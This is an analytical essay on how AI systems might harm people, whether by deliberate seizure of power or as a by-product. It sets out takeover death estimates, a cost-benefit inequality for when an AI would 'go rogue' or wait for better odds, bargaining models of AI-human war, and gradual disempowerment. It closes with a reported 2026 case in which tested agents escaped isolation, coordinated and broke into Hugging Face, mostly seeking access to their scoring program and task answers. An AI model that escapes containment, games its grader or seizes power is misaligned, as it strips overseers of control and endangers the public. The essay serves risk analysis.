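Ryan Greenblatt divides the deaths by cause in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025). He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power and asks what would happen to the people alive at the time. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

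| Cause of death | Share of people killed, on average | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by the AIs | About 30% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% | 5% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | No figure, but a small part of the total | 4% |
| All causes together | About 50% | About 25% |

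The average shares add up to more than the total because the same people could die from more than one cause.

Greenblatt thinks AIs with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But his category of industrial expansion covers all three kinds of harm: boiling the oceans with waste heat would be by-product harm, taking living things apart for energy and materials would be predation, and killing people who were mildly in the way would be obstacle removal. His estimates therefore don't show what share of the deaths would be by-products in the strict sense.

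Greenblatt's estimate for expansion depends mainly on whether AIs would have some slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else would reward them for it. He thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. He puts the chance of a slight motive at 85 per cent, and the chance that it would fail to save people at 20 per cent. Together these give roughly a 70 per cent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. After adjusting for AIs that care a good deal and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity.

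That result depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure, which one commenter would put no higher than 10 to 15 per cent. With 15 per cent, Greenblatt's first calculation gives a 12 per cent chance that a slight motive saves people, so expansion would probably kill most of them.

Another objection, in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than filling 1 per cent of the pantry with apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, and that people show this kind of concern all the time. This clarifies the definition but leaves open how likely an AI is to have such a motive.

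Greenblatt expects that the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody, depending on what helped the AIs to win. Weaker AIs would be more likely to kill on a large scale, because they would find it harder to secure power in any other way, but they might spare people they needed as allies for a while. Slight concern for people would not stop AIs from killing them if sparing them put the takeover at risk, just as a farmer who cared slightly about wolves would still shoot them if his fence might fail.

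All these deaths depend on a takeover. If the chance of a takeover were 10 per cent, Greenblatt's figures would imply an expected death toll of about 5 per cent of people, with industrial expansion causing more than half of the deaths. Better incentives that halved the chance of a takeover would halve the expected deaths from every cause, including by-products that the incentives did not address directly. This is the strongest argument for the two-stage reading, but it depends on whether incentives would prevent the seizure.

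### When seizing power would be worthwhile

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith says that writers on AI risk often leave instrumental convergence too vague, and that he did so himself in earlier work. Power may be useful to an AI without being worth seizing. Carlsmith uses "going rogue" to mean seeking power in ways the AI's makers did not intend. An AI has reason to go rogue only if it expects to do better that way than by taking its best alternative. Becker's offender makes the same kind of comparison.

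Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how satisfied she is with her current life, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid getting caught.

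The four considerations fit into a rough inequality. Let q be the chance of success, A the value of the prize, I the agent's dislike of what it must do to win, L the loss from failing, and N the value of its best alternative. Going rogue is worthwhile when

q(A − I) − (1 − q)L > N.

Suppose an AI values control of the world at 100, but its aversion to the steps needed to seize it reduces that to 80. It would lose 60 by failing and can get 30 by doing its job. With an even chance of success, going rogue is worth only 10 (half of 80 minus half of 60), so the AI keeps working. Developers could lower the odds of success with better security, train the AI to be more averse to deception, or make honest work more rewarding for it. Carlsmith thinks safety researchers have neglected combining such measures in favour of seeking either perfect motives or perfect containment.

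*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an AI might find power very useful for its goals and still refuse to disempower humanity to get it. In the inequality, such an AI has a very large I. This is a fair objection to arguments that move straight from the usefulness of power to a prediction of catastrophe. But it gives no reason to expect the same refusal from an AI that is indifferent to people, for which I is zero or reflects only practical inconvenience.

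A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's analysis, expects misaligned AIs to see almost no value in the best harmless alternatives to seizing power, because their values would hardly overlap with people's. An AI in that position might also have little to lose by failing, since shutdown would only deprive it of a future it didn't want.

Even a good alternative may delay a seizure instead of preventing it. Suppose the AI in the example expects its chance of success to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 next year. Going rogue then would be worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 60, or 66. Waiting is much better than attacking now, which fits the opportunity-cost argument, but the AI is waiting in order to attack. Its restraint this year is therefore weak evidence about what it will do next year. Waiting is also risky for the AI, since the developers might retrain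 or replace it in the meantime.

The argument is weakest against an AI that could take over easily and in many different ways. Carlsmith notes that such an AI wouldn't have to worry much about failure and could probably find a method it didn't mind. With q at 0.99 and I at 0, going rogue is worth 98.4, so only an alternative worth almost as much as the whole world would stop it from going rogue. The AI could also continue its honest work after the takeover if it wanted to, so it would gain the prize on top of what it already had.

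Much of the older writing assumes a single AI with this kind of advantage. Carlsmith finds the assumption disturbingly plausible if AI improves extremely fast, but far from certain. The first superintelligence would appear in a world that already had many slightly weaker AIs, some of them working on security or helping to monitor it. Other developers' systems would be improving too.

However, this protection relies on AIs that might seek power. They could cooperate against people, or each could stop obeying at about the same time without agreeing to. Carlsmith therefore thinks people may be able to avoid one all-powerful AI and still depend on many AIs choosing not to seize power. Whether the opportunity-cost argument is enough to keep people safe then depends on how each AI rates its chances of succeeding.

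### Goldstein's model of war

People can offer an AI terms instead of waiting for it to decide. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein models war as failed bargaining, as Barnett does in his case for compromise. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, reason strategically and have roughly as much power as humanity.

Let p be the AI's chance of winning a war and d the share of the disputed resources that the war would destroy. The AI can expect a share of p(1 − d) from fighting, and people can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides do better from peace if the AI's share lies between

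p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

(Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), evidently a slip, since that is what people can expect from war.)

If the resources are worth 100, the AI has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of them, each side can expect 40 from war. Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 40 and 60 is better for both, a range equal to the 20 that war would destroy. Goldstein accepts that this creates a bias towards peace, but argues that the usual causes of failed bargains would be especially likely between people and AIs.

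Disagreement about who would win a fight can prevent an AI and people from reaching a bargain. Suppose fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources, leaving the winner 80 units out of 100. If the AI thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it will want at least 56 units. If people think the AI's chance is only 40 per cent, they will want at least 48. These demands add up to 104, so no division of the 100 units satisfies both sides. With losses of this size, the bargain fails whenever the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds people's estimate of them by more than 25 percentage points.

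Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such gaps. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely an AI is to win a war, and nobody has fought a war against AIs. Each side may also bluff. People may be overconfident because they have only known AI as an obedient tool, and some leaders might not realise that they need to bargain.

A bargain can also fail when both sides agree about the odds, if one of them is getting stronger. Suppose the two sides share out 10 of the 100 this year and the other 90 later. A war this year would settle both amounts, so each side could still expect 40 from it. If they don't fight this year, the AI's chance of winning a later war will rise to 90 per cent.

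In the later talks, the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 90, or 64.8, from fighting. It would accept nothing less, leaving people at most 25.2. Even if the AI gave them all 10 this year, they would end up with at most 35.2, less than the 40 they expect from attacking now.

Both sides would prefer an equal split, which would give each of them 50. But the AI cannot credibly promise to share equally, because its half of the later resources would be worth 45, and by then it could expect 64.8 from breaking its word. People therefore have a reason to attack first, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack before they do. Plentiful opportunities for lawful profit don't remove the problem, because people still can't be sure how the AI will behave once it is stronger.

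A smaller change would make a deal possible. In this example, people prefer peace as long as the AI's later chance of winning stays below about 83 per cent. Goldstein cites Fearon's finding that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining peacefully while power shifts steadily, and concludes that sudden jumps in AI capability are among the most dangerous shifts. Some disputes would be hard to settle even if power shifted slowly, because they are over sources of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and people who let an AI improve itself become weaker relative to it.

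Once a war began, both sides might want to limit it and still fail. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. On these figures, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Mutual restraint is easier for human armies because both have cities and civilians to protect, while AIs may have neither. The AIs' data centres may also be in human cities, so people who attacked the AIs might kill many other people as a by-product.

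Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast those capabilities grow, and more trade between people and AIs. The opportunity-cost argument applies most directly to trade, because trade makes peace worth more to both sides.

One commenter on *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* praised the paper but rejected its assumption that "human level" covers a wide middle range of AI capabilities. Another doubted there would be one human side and one AI side. Goldstein replied that the model needs only an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, with enough power to compete strategically with human states. A third commenter pictured an AI disaster as something like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with.

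Goldstein accepts that the model doesn't apply to very unequal opponents, so it covers fewer AIs if the human-level range is narrow. He notes that such models don't apply to people who step on anthills, since the losses from fighting shrink as one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger. Some accounts of AI catastrophe instead describe harm like a hurricane's, which doesn't depend on winning anything first.

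### Losing control without a seizure

People can have the power to prevent a harm and still fail to use it. The anglers downstream could stop the farmer's polluting drain, but they may not know about it, or they may know and not complain because they like his mutton. Similarly, Marklund and colleagues' coding agent could black out an electricity grid while its operators were still fully able to switch it off.

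Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control more slowly. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because these systems can't run without people. People vote and choose what to buy, but they also supply the work, the taxes and the soldiers. If machines could do all of this better, there would be less pressure on these systems to serve people, and votes and purchases would have less effect.

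People could lose their economic power without any AI planning it. A firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that lets faster and cheaper AIs decide. Workers see little point in training for jobs that machines will soon do, which makes employers rely on machines even more. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If wages fell to almost nothing, most people would lose their main source of spending power, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

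The same change would affect government. A state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens' work or consent. Companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow automation. Kulveit and colleagues think that attempts to fix one system at a time would fail because of such connections between systems.

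Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably get food, shelter or energy, and extinction becomes possible. The paper does not estimate how many people would die, but the deaths it describes would come from losing access to these necessities, without any attack.

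The paper answers two obvious objections. The first is that new technology has usually made people better off. The paper replies that earlier machines did particular tasks and left people with others, whereas AI could replace human thinking almost everywhere. The second objection is that people would notice and act together. The paper replies that those who held back would lose out to those who didn't.

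Both replies are reasonable, but they don't show that the process would lead to the more severe outcome. People might live comfortably from shares or public payments, as the paper acknowledges. States don't always abandon citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, although it was already one before it found the oil. The more severe outcome requires people to lose their property or their political power as well as their jobs.

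A deliberate seizure could still come at the end, if people tried to take back control and AIs that ran most of the economy resisted. By then, the gradual process would have raised q in Carlsmith's comparison to nearly 1. Resistance would carry little risk for the AIs, so the opportunity-cost argument would give little reason to expect them to hold back.

### Being outbid for energy

The economics writer Noah Smith makes an exception to the reassuring argument from comparative advantage for the case in which AI outbids people for energy. *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes this case. In that case, people may still have some work worth doing, yet not earn enough from it to buy what they need.

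Suppose a household has an income of 100 and needs 10 units of electricity to live. At a price of 1 per unit, it spends a tenth of its income on electricity. Data centres then become so productive that their operators can earn 20 from each unit, and the operators bid the price up to nearly that level. The household's 10 units now cost almost 200, nearly twice its income.

The data centres would be better off without competition from households, but they haven't robbed anyone. They harm the households only by paying more than the households can. The harm is a by-product of the honest trade that gives the AI an excellent alternative to crime, and it grows with the AI's productivity. An AI that earned only 2 from each unit would never have pushed the price above 2, and the household could have managed.

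If the household owned a share in a power station that produced 10 units, the higher price would raise its income by as much as its bill. Higher prices would also encourage companies to build more power stations, and a government could reserve some electricity for homes. So the danger is greatest for people who live on wages and own no energy or land, in countries whose governments won't or can't protect them. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether governments would still protect them.

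### Lo and Zhao's two populations

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the economists Andrew Lo and Zhao (2026) give deliberate choice almost no role. They treat AI systems as a population that grows by natural selection. Copies of a model earn money that pays for more copies, and the kinds of model that earn and spread fastest become more common, even if no AI wants this.

Each copy of an AI model either helps people, which slows its own growth, or devotes all its resources to making more copies. Occasionally, a fault shared by a model's copies, such as a software flaw, disables them all at once, and people then restore some of them. If people restore only the helpful copies, a model that has some can recover, so natural selection can favour it despite its slower growth between failures.

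Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each training cycle and c the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. Let a be the model's ability to repair itself, divided by people's ability to repair it. If people always identify the helpful copies and give them no reward except restoration, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

p/c − (1 − p)a,

or zero if this is negative. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, the share is 0.20 − 0.98a. Models that can't repair themselves will help people with a fifth of their copies, and greater independence reduces the share.

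Another assumption in the model is that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink, with both effects increasing as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. For example, the population might grow by 5 per cent a generation without AI. Very abundant AI might add 80 percentage points to that rate if it were entirely helpful, or subtract 20 if it were entirely self-directed.

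| AI's own repair capacity as a fraction of people's | Share of copies that help | Human growth per generation when AI is very abundant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | About 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | About −5% |
| 0.25 | 0 | −15% |

In the third row, selection still favours some help for people, but too little to sustain them. If the AI population can also outgrow the human population without human help, it keeps expanding while people die out. The decline may reinforce itself, because a smaller human population can repair fewer systems, which raises a and leaves AIs with even less reason to help.

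The case in the first row is safer because AIs that can't repair themselves need people, so a shrinking human population leaves them exposed to the next failure. This resembles Mohseni's point about dependence. Lo and Zhao show that, under their assumptions, such AIs cannot drive the human population to zero.

The helpful share does not depend on how productive the AIs are in ordinary times, because productivity cancels out of the formula. A model that makes twice as many copies gives up twice as many by helping, but it also grows twice as fast, so the balance stays the same. The opportunity-cost argument therefore centres on a quantity that does not affect how much help selection favours. How much it favours depends on whether AIs still need people and whether people reward the ones that help.

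People may stop checking how an AI behaves, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from the result, including those who leave the checking to others. In the model, if the benefits are entirely shared, people who check have fewer descendants than those who don't, and eventually nobody checks. This part of the argument is less convincing for real societies, which can pay inspectors out of taxes and change their policy much faster than their population changes.

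The larger weakness is that Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI activity reduces human growth, without modelling how it would do so. Their results show what would follow from that assumption but aren't evidence for it. They also acknowledge that the upper limit p/c depends on the assumed length of a training cycle, so the exact figures mean little. Their model is most useful for showing that selection could erode AI's helpfulness without any AI deciding to turn against people.

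### Which scenarios the argument reaches

The two-stage reading, in which an AI must deliberately seize power before it can cause a catastrophe, is right about only some catastrophes. If people are determined and able to stop an AI, it must overcome them before it can ruin them. But people can also fail to notice a harm, disagree about it, or profit from it until they can no longer stop it.

| Scenario | Does the opportunity-cost argument apply? |
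|---|---|
| An AI considers a seizure that could well fail | Yes, though it may only persuade the AI to wait |
| People and AIs misjudge the odds of war, or one side fears the other's growth | In part: peace is worth more to both, but they may not reach or trust a deal |
| An AI is almost certain that a seizure would succeed | Hardly, because it would give up almost nothing |
| Industry kills people after a seizure | Only by preventing the seizure |
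| AIs outbid people or gradually replace them | No, because the harm comes from lawful work |
| A by-product causes a disaster before anyone acts | No |

The first row may describe an important period, when AIs are capable enough to profit from trade but still have good reason to fear a fight. During that period, the argument supports measures such as stronger security and lawful ways for AIs to pursue their goals. But the argument can't show how long the period will last, and an AI that behaves well throughout it might value peace or might be waiting for better odds.

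## Whether people do less harm as they become more capable

Much of the opportunity-cost argument's appeal comes from the familiar fact that people who can earn a good living seldom rob anyone. If the causes of that pattern would also act on an AI, the pattern is some evidence that capable AIs would leave people's property alone. But capable people also tend to drive, fly, build and buy more than others, and these activities do harm too.

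### Intelligence and violent crime

Sweden's records allow an unusually thorough test because the country used to conscript nearly all young men and test their reasoning at about 18. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with court records up to 2009. They counted convictions for violent offences, including robbery, assault, threats and arson, but not sexual offences.

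The test had a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. On such a scale, nearly four-fifths of men score between 3 and 7. Brothers in the study with no violent conviction averaged 5.2, and those with at least one averaged 3.8. Convicted robbers averaged 3.6. The conviction rate fell across the whole scale as scores rose, so a few men with very low scores don't account for the pattern.

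Men who score well might have fewer convictions only because they come from better homes. Adjusting for family income, having a single mother and town size barely changed the result, but census records capture only part of an upbringing. Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers, who share much that a census doesn't record. If family background fully explained the link between scores and convictions, the higher-scoring brother would be as likely to have a conviction as the other.

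Their probit model places each man's risk on a bell curve. A coefficient of −0.19 means that each extra point on the test moves him 0.19 standard deviations towards lower risk. To turn this into percentages, we can start with a man who has a 6.6 per cent chance of a violent conviction, the rate among the full brothers, and calculate the model's prediction for someone who scores one standard deviation higher on the test.

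| Who is compared | Coefficient per point | Chance of conviction for the higher scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Men in general | −0.19 | 3.0% |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 | 3.4% |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.13 | 3.9% |
| Full brothers | −0.10 | 4.4% |

The link is weaker between men who share more background, and between full brothers it is about half as strong as among men in general. Part of this drop comes from test error, which matters more when the true scores are close together. Frisell and colleagues calculate that with a reasonably reliable test, error alone would have brought the coefficient for full brothers to between −0.14 and −0.17. Shared family circumstances probably explain the rest of the drop. Frisell and colleagues conclude that most of the link remains after allowing for childhood environment.

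That still doesn't establish that intelligence itself makes men less likely to commit crimes. Brothers differ in impulsiveness as well as intelligence, and comparing them can't easily separate the two. Convictions are also an imperfect measure of crime. Frisell and colleagues think less able offenders are probably easier to identify and fare worse under interrogation. If men who scored one standard deviation higher committed the same acts but were a little less than half as likely to be convicted, that would account for the whole difference in the first row.

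Escaping conviction seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because studies that ask people about their own offences also find a link between intelligence and offending. But any part of the gap that it does explain weakens the optimist's case, because it means more intelligent offenders get away with more.

Violent crime also only loosely matches the kind of harm that the opportunity-cost argument covers, so crimes committed for money are a closer test. A robber gains from his victim, but a man who punches someone in a bar usually doesn't, and better-paid work would not change what he gets out of the punch.

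### Schooling, wages and windfalls

The economist Lance Lochner builds the opportunity-cost argument into a model of a whole working life in *Education, Work, and Crime* (2004). People divide their time between learning, working and crime, and learning raises their wage. As in Becker's account, people with higher wages give up more earnings when they spend time on crime or in prison. Lochner adds that people may also lose skills in prison.

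Skill can also make people better at some crimes. Lochner assumes that education doesn't increase what a car thief makes from stealing but helps a forger, a fraudster or an embezzler. His model therefore predicts that street crime falls as people become older and better educated, while white-collar crime falls more slowly or rises. He reports broad support for these predictions in a long-running survey of young Americans and in national arrest records.

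The prediction about white-collar crime is more relevant to AI. Software can't physically rob anyone, but it could commit fraud and forgery, which mostly involve documents, accounts and persuasion. An AI that was very good at lawful office work would already have most of the skills needed for these crimes, so its gains from crime could rise along with its lawful earnings.

Crime usually accompanies a job rather than replacing it. Lochner notes that more than 90 per cent of young American men who committed crimes in 1980 also earned over $100 from lawful work that year. Among state prisoners in 1986, 69 per cent had a job at the time of their arrest.

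In a later review, Lochner cites several studies in which higher wages reduced crime. He had warned in the 2004 paper that such evidence is hard to interpret, because wages depend partly on earlier choices. A teenager who expects to live by crime has less reason to study, so his low wage may result from his plans rather than cause them.

According to a student paper by Huynh (2015), Lochner and the economist Enrico Moretti tried to get around this problem with a statistical method designed to separate the effect of schooling from the traits of people who choose to stay in school. They estimated that an extra year of school lowers the chance of being in prison by about 0.14 percentage points for white Americans and 0.41 points for black Americans.

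Opportunity cost may not fully explain why education reduces crime. Lochner (2008) points out that education might instead "socialise" people, so that they would prefer not to commit crimes even if the crimes paid. Better wages can make honest work more profitable even for someone with no scruples, but socialisation works by giving people scruples. An AI that remained indifferent to people would, by definition, not have been socialised in this way.

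*Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a windfall reduces crime, as it should if people steal because they are short of money. The study matched lottery players to criminal convictions in Sweden and to imprisonment in the United States. Winning had no statistically significant effect in either country, even among people at high risk of offending. An earlier version by Cesarini and colleagues, which covered only Sweden, could rule out an effect one-fifth as large as the difference in crime between people with higher and lower incomes would suggest.

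*No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders* compared siblings among more than 650,000 people in Finland. It similarly found no causal link between a family's income during childhood and the children's later arrests for violent crime.

These results are compatible with the strict form of the opportunity-cost argument. A lottery prize makes the winner richer but doesn't raise what he can earn in an hour of honest work, so the simplest version of Becker's model predicts no change in crime. The results do count against the looser argument that an AI with plenty of money would have no need to steal, because lottery winners have less need to steal than before and their convictions don't noticeably fall.

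### The richest tenth and the climate

Greenhouse gas emissions cause by-product harm on a very large scale. Someone who drives to work gains nothing from making the Amazon hotter, and would get to work just as quickly if nobody lived there.

Emissions rise steeply with income. In *High-income groups disproportionately contribute to climate extremes worldwide*, Schöngart, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) used climate models to estimate how much cooler the world would have been in 2020 if particular income groups had emitted nothing since 1990. They attributed most emissions to the people who consumed the goods, but attributed emissions from investment in productive capital to the firms' owners. The world warmed by about 0.61°C between 1990 and 2020.

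| Income group worldwide | Share of the warming | Contribution compared with the average person's | Warming if everyone had emitted at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 65% | 6.5 times | 2.9°C |
| Richest 1% | 20% | 20 times | 6.7°C |
| Richest 0.1% | 8% | 77 times | 12.2°C |

If everyone had emitted like people in the poorer half of the world, there would have been hardly any further warming. The best estimate of the richest tenth's contribution is 0.40°C, with a range of 0.27 to 0.56°C across the models' uncertainty.

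Much of the damage falls on people other than those who cause it. Schöngart and colleagues counted months so hot that they would have occurred only once a century in a pre-industrial climate. They linked about 2.5 extra such months per century in the Amazon to the richest tenth of Americans, and about 2.7 to the richest tenth of people in China. Western Europe and western North America, where many of the largest emitters live, face smaller increases than the Amazon.

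Income is a rough measure of capability, since an heir may be rich without being good at anything. But it reflects how much a person can get done, by working or by paying others, and the ability to get things done is what makes a capable AI useful or dangerous. People with high incomes have excellent alternatives to theft, yet they do far more incidental harm than people with low incomes.

### When richer people do less harm per unit

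As in the 100-hour example, total harm could fall if harm per unit fell faster than output rose. *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, by the UN's International Resource Panel, reports that people in high-income countries each use six times as much material as people in low-income countries and have ten times the climate impact.

Average income in the richer countries is much more than ten times that in the poorer ones, even after adjusting for prices, so each unit of income does less harm there. If income is 25 times as high, for example, the climate impact of each unit is 60 per cent lower, but each person still does ten times as much harm as someone in the poorer countries.

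Comparing people instead of countries gives a less encouraging result. The richest tenth of the world's population accounted for nearly half the emissions in 2019, according to Schöngart and colleagues, and by most estimates they also received about half the world's income. Their emissions per unit of income were therefore close to the average.

Countries can also appear cleaner when only domestic pollution is counted, because they have moved polluting production abroad. Upper-middle-income countries have more than doubled their resource use in the past 50 years. The International Resource Panel attributes this partly to their own construction and partly to high-income countries relocating resource-intensive production to them.

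Some harms have declined as people have become more capable. Sulphur pollution in the United States and western Europe, for example, has fallen steeply since the 1970s, even though both economies have grown. Governments required power stations to remove sulphur from their smoke, and gas became cheap enough to replace much of the coal. People who had enough to eat were also more willing to pay for clean air, and they could vote for it.

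A comparison of two rich regions supports the same conclusion. Schöngart and colleagues estimate that the average American contributed about 5.5 times as much to recent warming as the average person worldwide, and the average citizen of the European Union about 2.8 times as much. American incomes are higher than those in the EU, but less than twice as high after adjusting for prices. Higher fuel taxes, smaller cars and denser cities in the EU probably explain part of the gap.

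People had a stronger reason to deal with sulphur than with carbon dioxide, because voters near a coal plant breathe its smoke, whereas carbon dioxide from one country warms all the others. An AI would have even less personal reason to limit pollution, because it doesn't breathe. It might still run clean factories if a regulator charged it for the damage or if waste was expensive, but it would have no preference for clean air unless someone gave it one.

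The International Resource Panel recommends "decoupling", which means getting more benefit from resource use while doing less environmental damage. According to a summary of the panel's report by IISD, a research institute, resource use will be 60 per cent higher in 2060 than in 2020 if current trends continue. Growing wealth has so far made much of production cleaner but has not reduced total resource use.

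### What people do to other species

Writers on AI risk often compare people's future with the fate of animals whose habitat is in the way of a building project. The comparison usually illustrates incidental harm, but people also drive animals towards extinction by catching and killing them for use.

The University of Queensland's *Guns, nets and bulldozers driving species loss* (2016) describes research led by Sean Maxwell on 8,688 species on the Red List, the main international register of species at risk. It reports that nearly three-quarters of the world's threatened species are at risk because people overharvest them or turn their habitat into farmland. A species can suffer from both, so counting threatened species doesn't show which does more damage.

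In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence for the global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. They screened 45,162 studies, kept 163 that compared at least two causes of decline, and used those comparisons to rank the causes.

| Cause | Overall rank | Usual kind of harm |
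|---|---|---|
| Changes in the use of land and sea, mainly for farming | 1 | Taking habitat, like the farmer's meadow |
| Direct exploitation: fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade | 2 | Predation |
| Pollution | 3 | By-product |

Changes in land and sea use did the most damage, though their lead over direct exploitation was too small to distinguish from chance. Both did significantly more damage than climate change and invasive species. Changes in land use were clearly the leading cause on land, while direct exploitation came first in the oceans, followed by climate change.

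The ranking is not the same everywhere, and nearly 30 per cent of the individual comparisons went against it. Jaureguiberry and colleagues also warn that researchers may have collected more data on animals that people hunt or fish, which could make exploitation look more important than it is. Even so, direct exploitation is too large a cause to treat as a minor addition to habitat loss. A trawler depends on the fish it catches, so most of the harm it does is predation, although its nets also kill unwanted animals.

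Greater capability also doesn't reliably reduce this predation. Engines and sonar let fishers catch far more than their ancestors could with oars, and technology has also given them better ways to earn a living on land. People still overfish because better equipment has raised the return from fishing as well as from other work. People also kill tens of billions of chickens a year for food, which figures on species loss don't capture because chickens are in no danger of extinction.

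A farmer who can buy cheap beef may stop hunting deer, but raising cattle requires pasture, and clearing land for it may destroy the woods where the deer live. A better alternative to hunting can therefore reduce predation while increasing habitat loss.

Supporters of the opportunity-cost argument could answer, as Barnett does about mosquitoes, that animals can't make agreements. People do differ from fish in this way, but the difference supports their argument only where the stronger party would gain more from an agreement than from taking what it wants.

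### Extending the human pattern to machines

Among people, higher intelligence is associated with less violence and antisocial behaviour. Some people see this as evidence against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. They think writers who expect a superintelligence to be deadly have not engaged enough with criminology.

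Critics compare this reasoning to an argument about the size and safety of rockets. Large rockets such as the Saturn V tend to blow up less often than small ones from start-ups, and the very small rockets that armies use blow up frequently. This pattern doesn't show that a rocket a hundred times the size of the Saturn V would be safe if engineers built it carelessly.

The other side replies that larger rockets explode less often because their explosions cost more, so their builders invest more in testing. Intelligent people's brains get no such extra testing, so the same explanation can't account for the link between intelligence and crime. They argue that anyone who claims intelligence and goals are unrelated in machines should explain why the two seem to be related in people.

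That people may do less harm as they become more capable is a fair challenge, and Lochner's model partly answers it. Everyone in the model has the same goal, to earn as much as possible over a lifetime. More able people commit fewer street crimes because they have more to lose, not because they are kinder. A difference in behaviour therefore doesn't have to come from a difference in goals. Even if intelligence did make people kinder, that would not contradict the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis covers every possible mind and human minds are a small and similar group.

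But that explanation also limits what we can learn about AI from the crime figures. A clever Swede who considers robbing a bank faces police who are stronger than he is, courts that can imprison him for years, and an employer who will probably not take him back. He also has human motives. He may dislike hurting people, and he may care what his family thinks. Comparing him with his brother shows how a difference in ability affects crime when most of these constraints and motives stay the same, so it doesn't show what a far more capable agent would do without them.

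Extrapolating from the statistics can't settle that either. For a mind ten standard deviations above the man with a 6.6 per cent risk, the coefficient for men in general gives about a one in 18 million chance of a violent conviction. But the top category on a nine-point scale like the Swedish one begins less than two standard deviations above the average, so the test results provide no evidence about a mind anywhere near that level. The calculation also measures convictions rather than harm, so it would count a superintelligence that nobody could convict as perfectly safe.

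Anyone who extends the human trend in crime should also extend the trend in emissions, which goes the other way. Extending the emissions trend requires fewer assumptions, because by-product harm grows with activity unless the harm per unit of activity falls fast enough to offset the growth. An AI with a limited goal or much cleaner technology could still be an exception.

The choice of human evidence should depend on how powerful the AI is. An AI that people can fine or switch off is in some ways like the men in the Swedish records, who had to reckon with the law. People's treatment of other species is a closer match for a superintelligence that nobody can restrain, because other species can't hold people to any rules. People have preyed on other species and destroyed their habitats on a large scale, even though many people like animals.

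## Whether harm by present AI systems is chosen or incidental

Burglars and trawlers are only analogies for AI, but there is now some direct evidence. In 2026, AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on a computer, broke into the systems of several real companies. None of the agents was a superintelligence, but language models write out much of their reasoning as they work, so investigators can often read why an agent did something. This written reasoning may leave out some of what influences a model's behavior, so it is good evidence of motive but not proof.

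### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must attack a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of secret text as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, and OpenAI gave METR's investigators about 1,300 transcripts.

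METR used an AI system to sort the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| What the agent hoped to gain | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Help for other agents | 21 |

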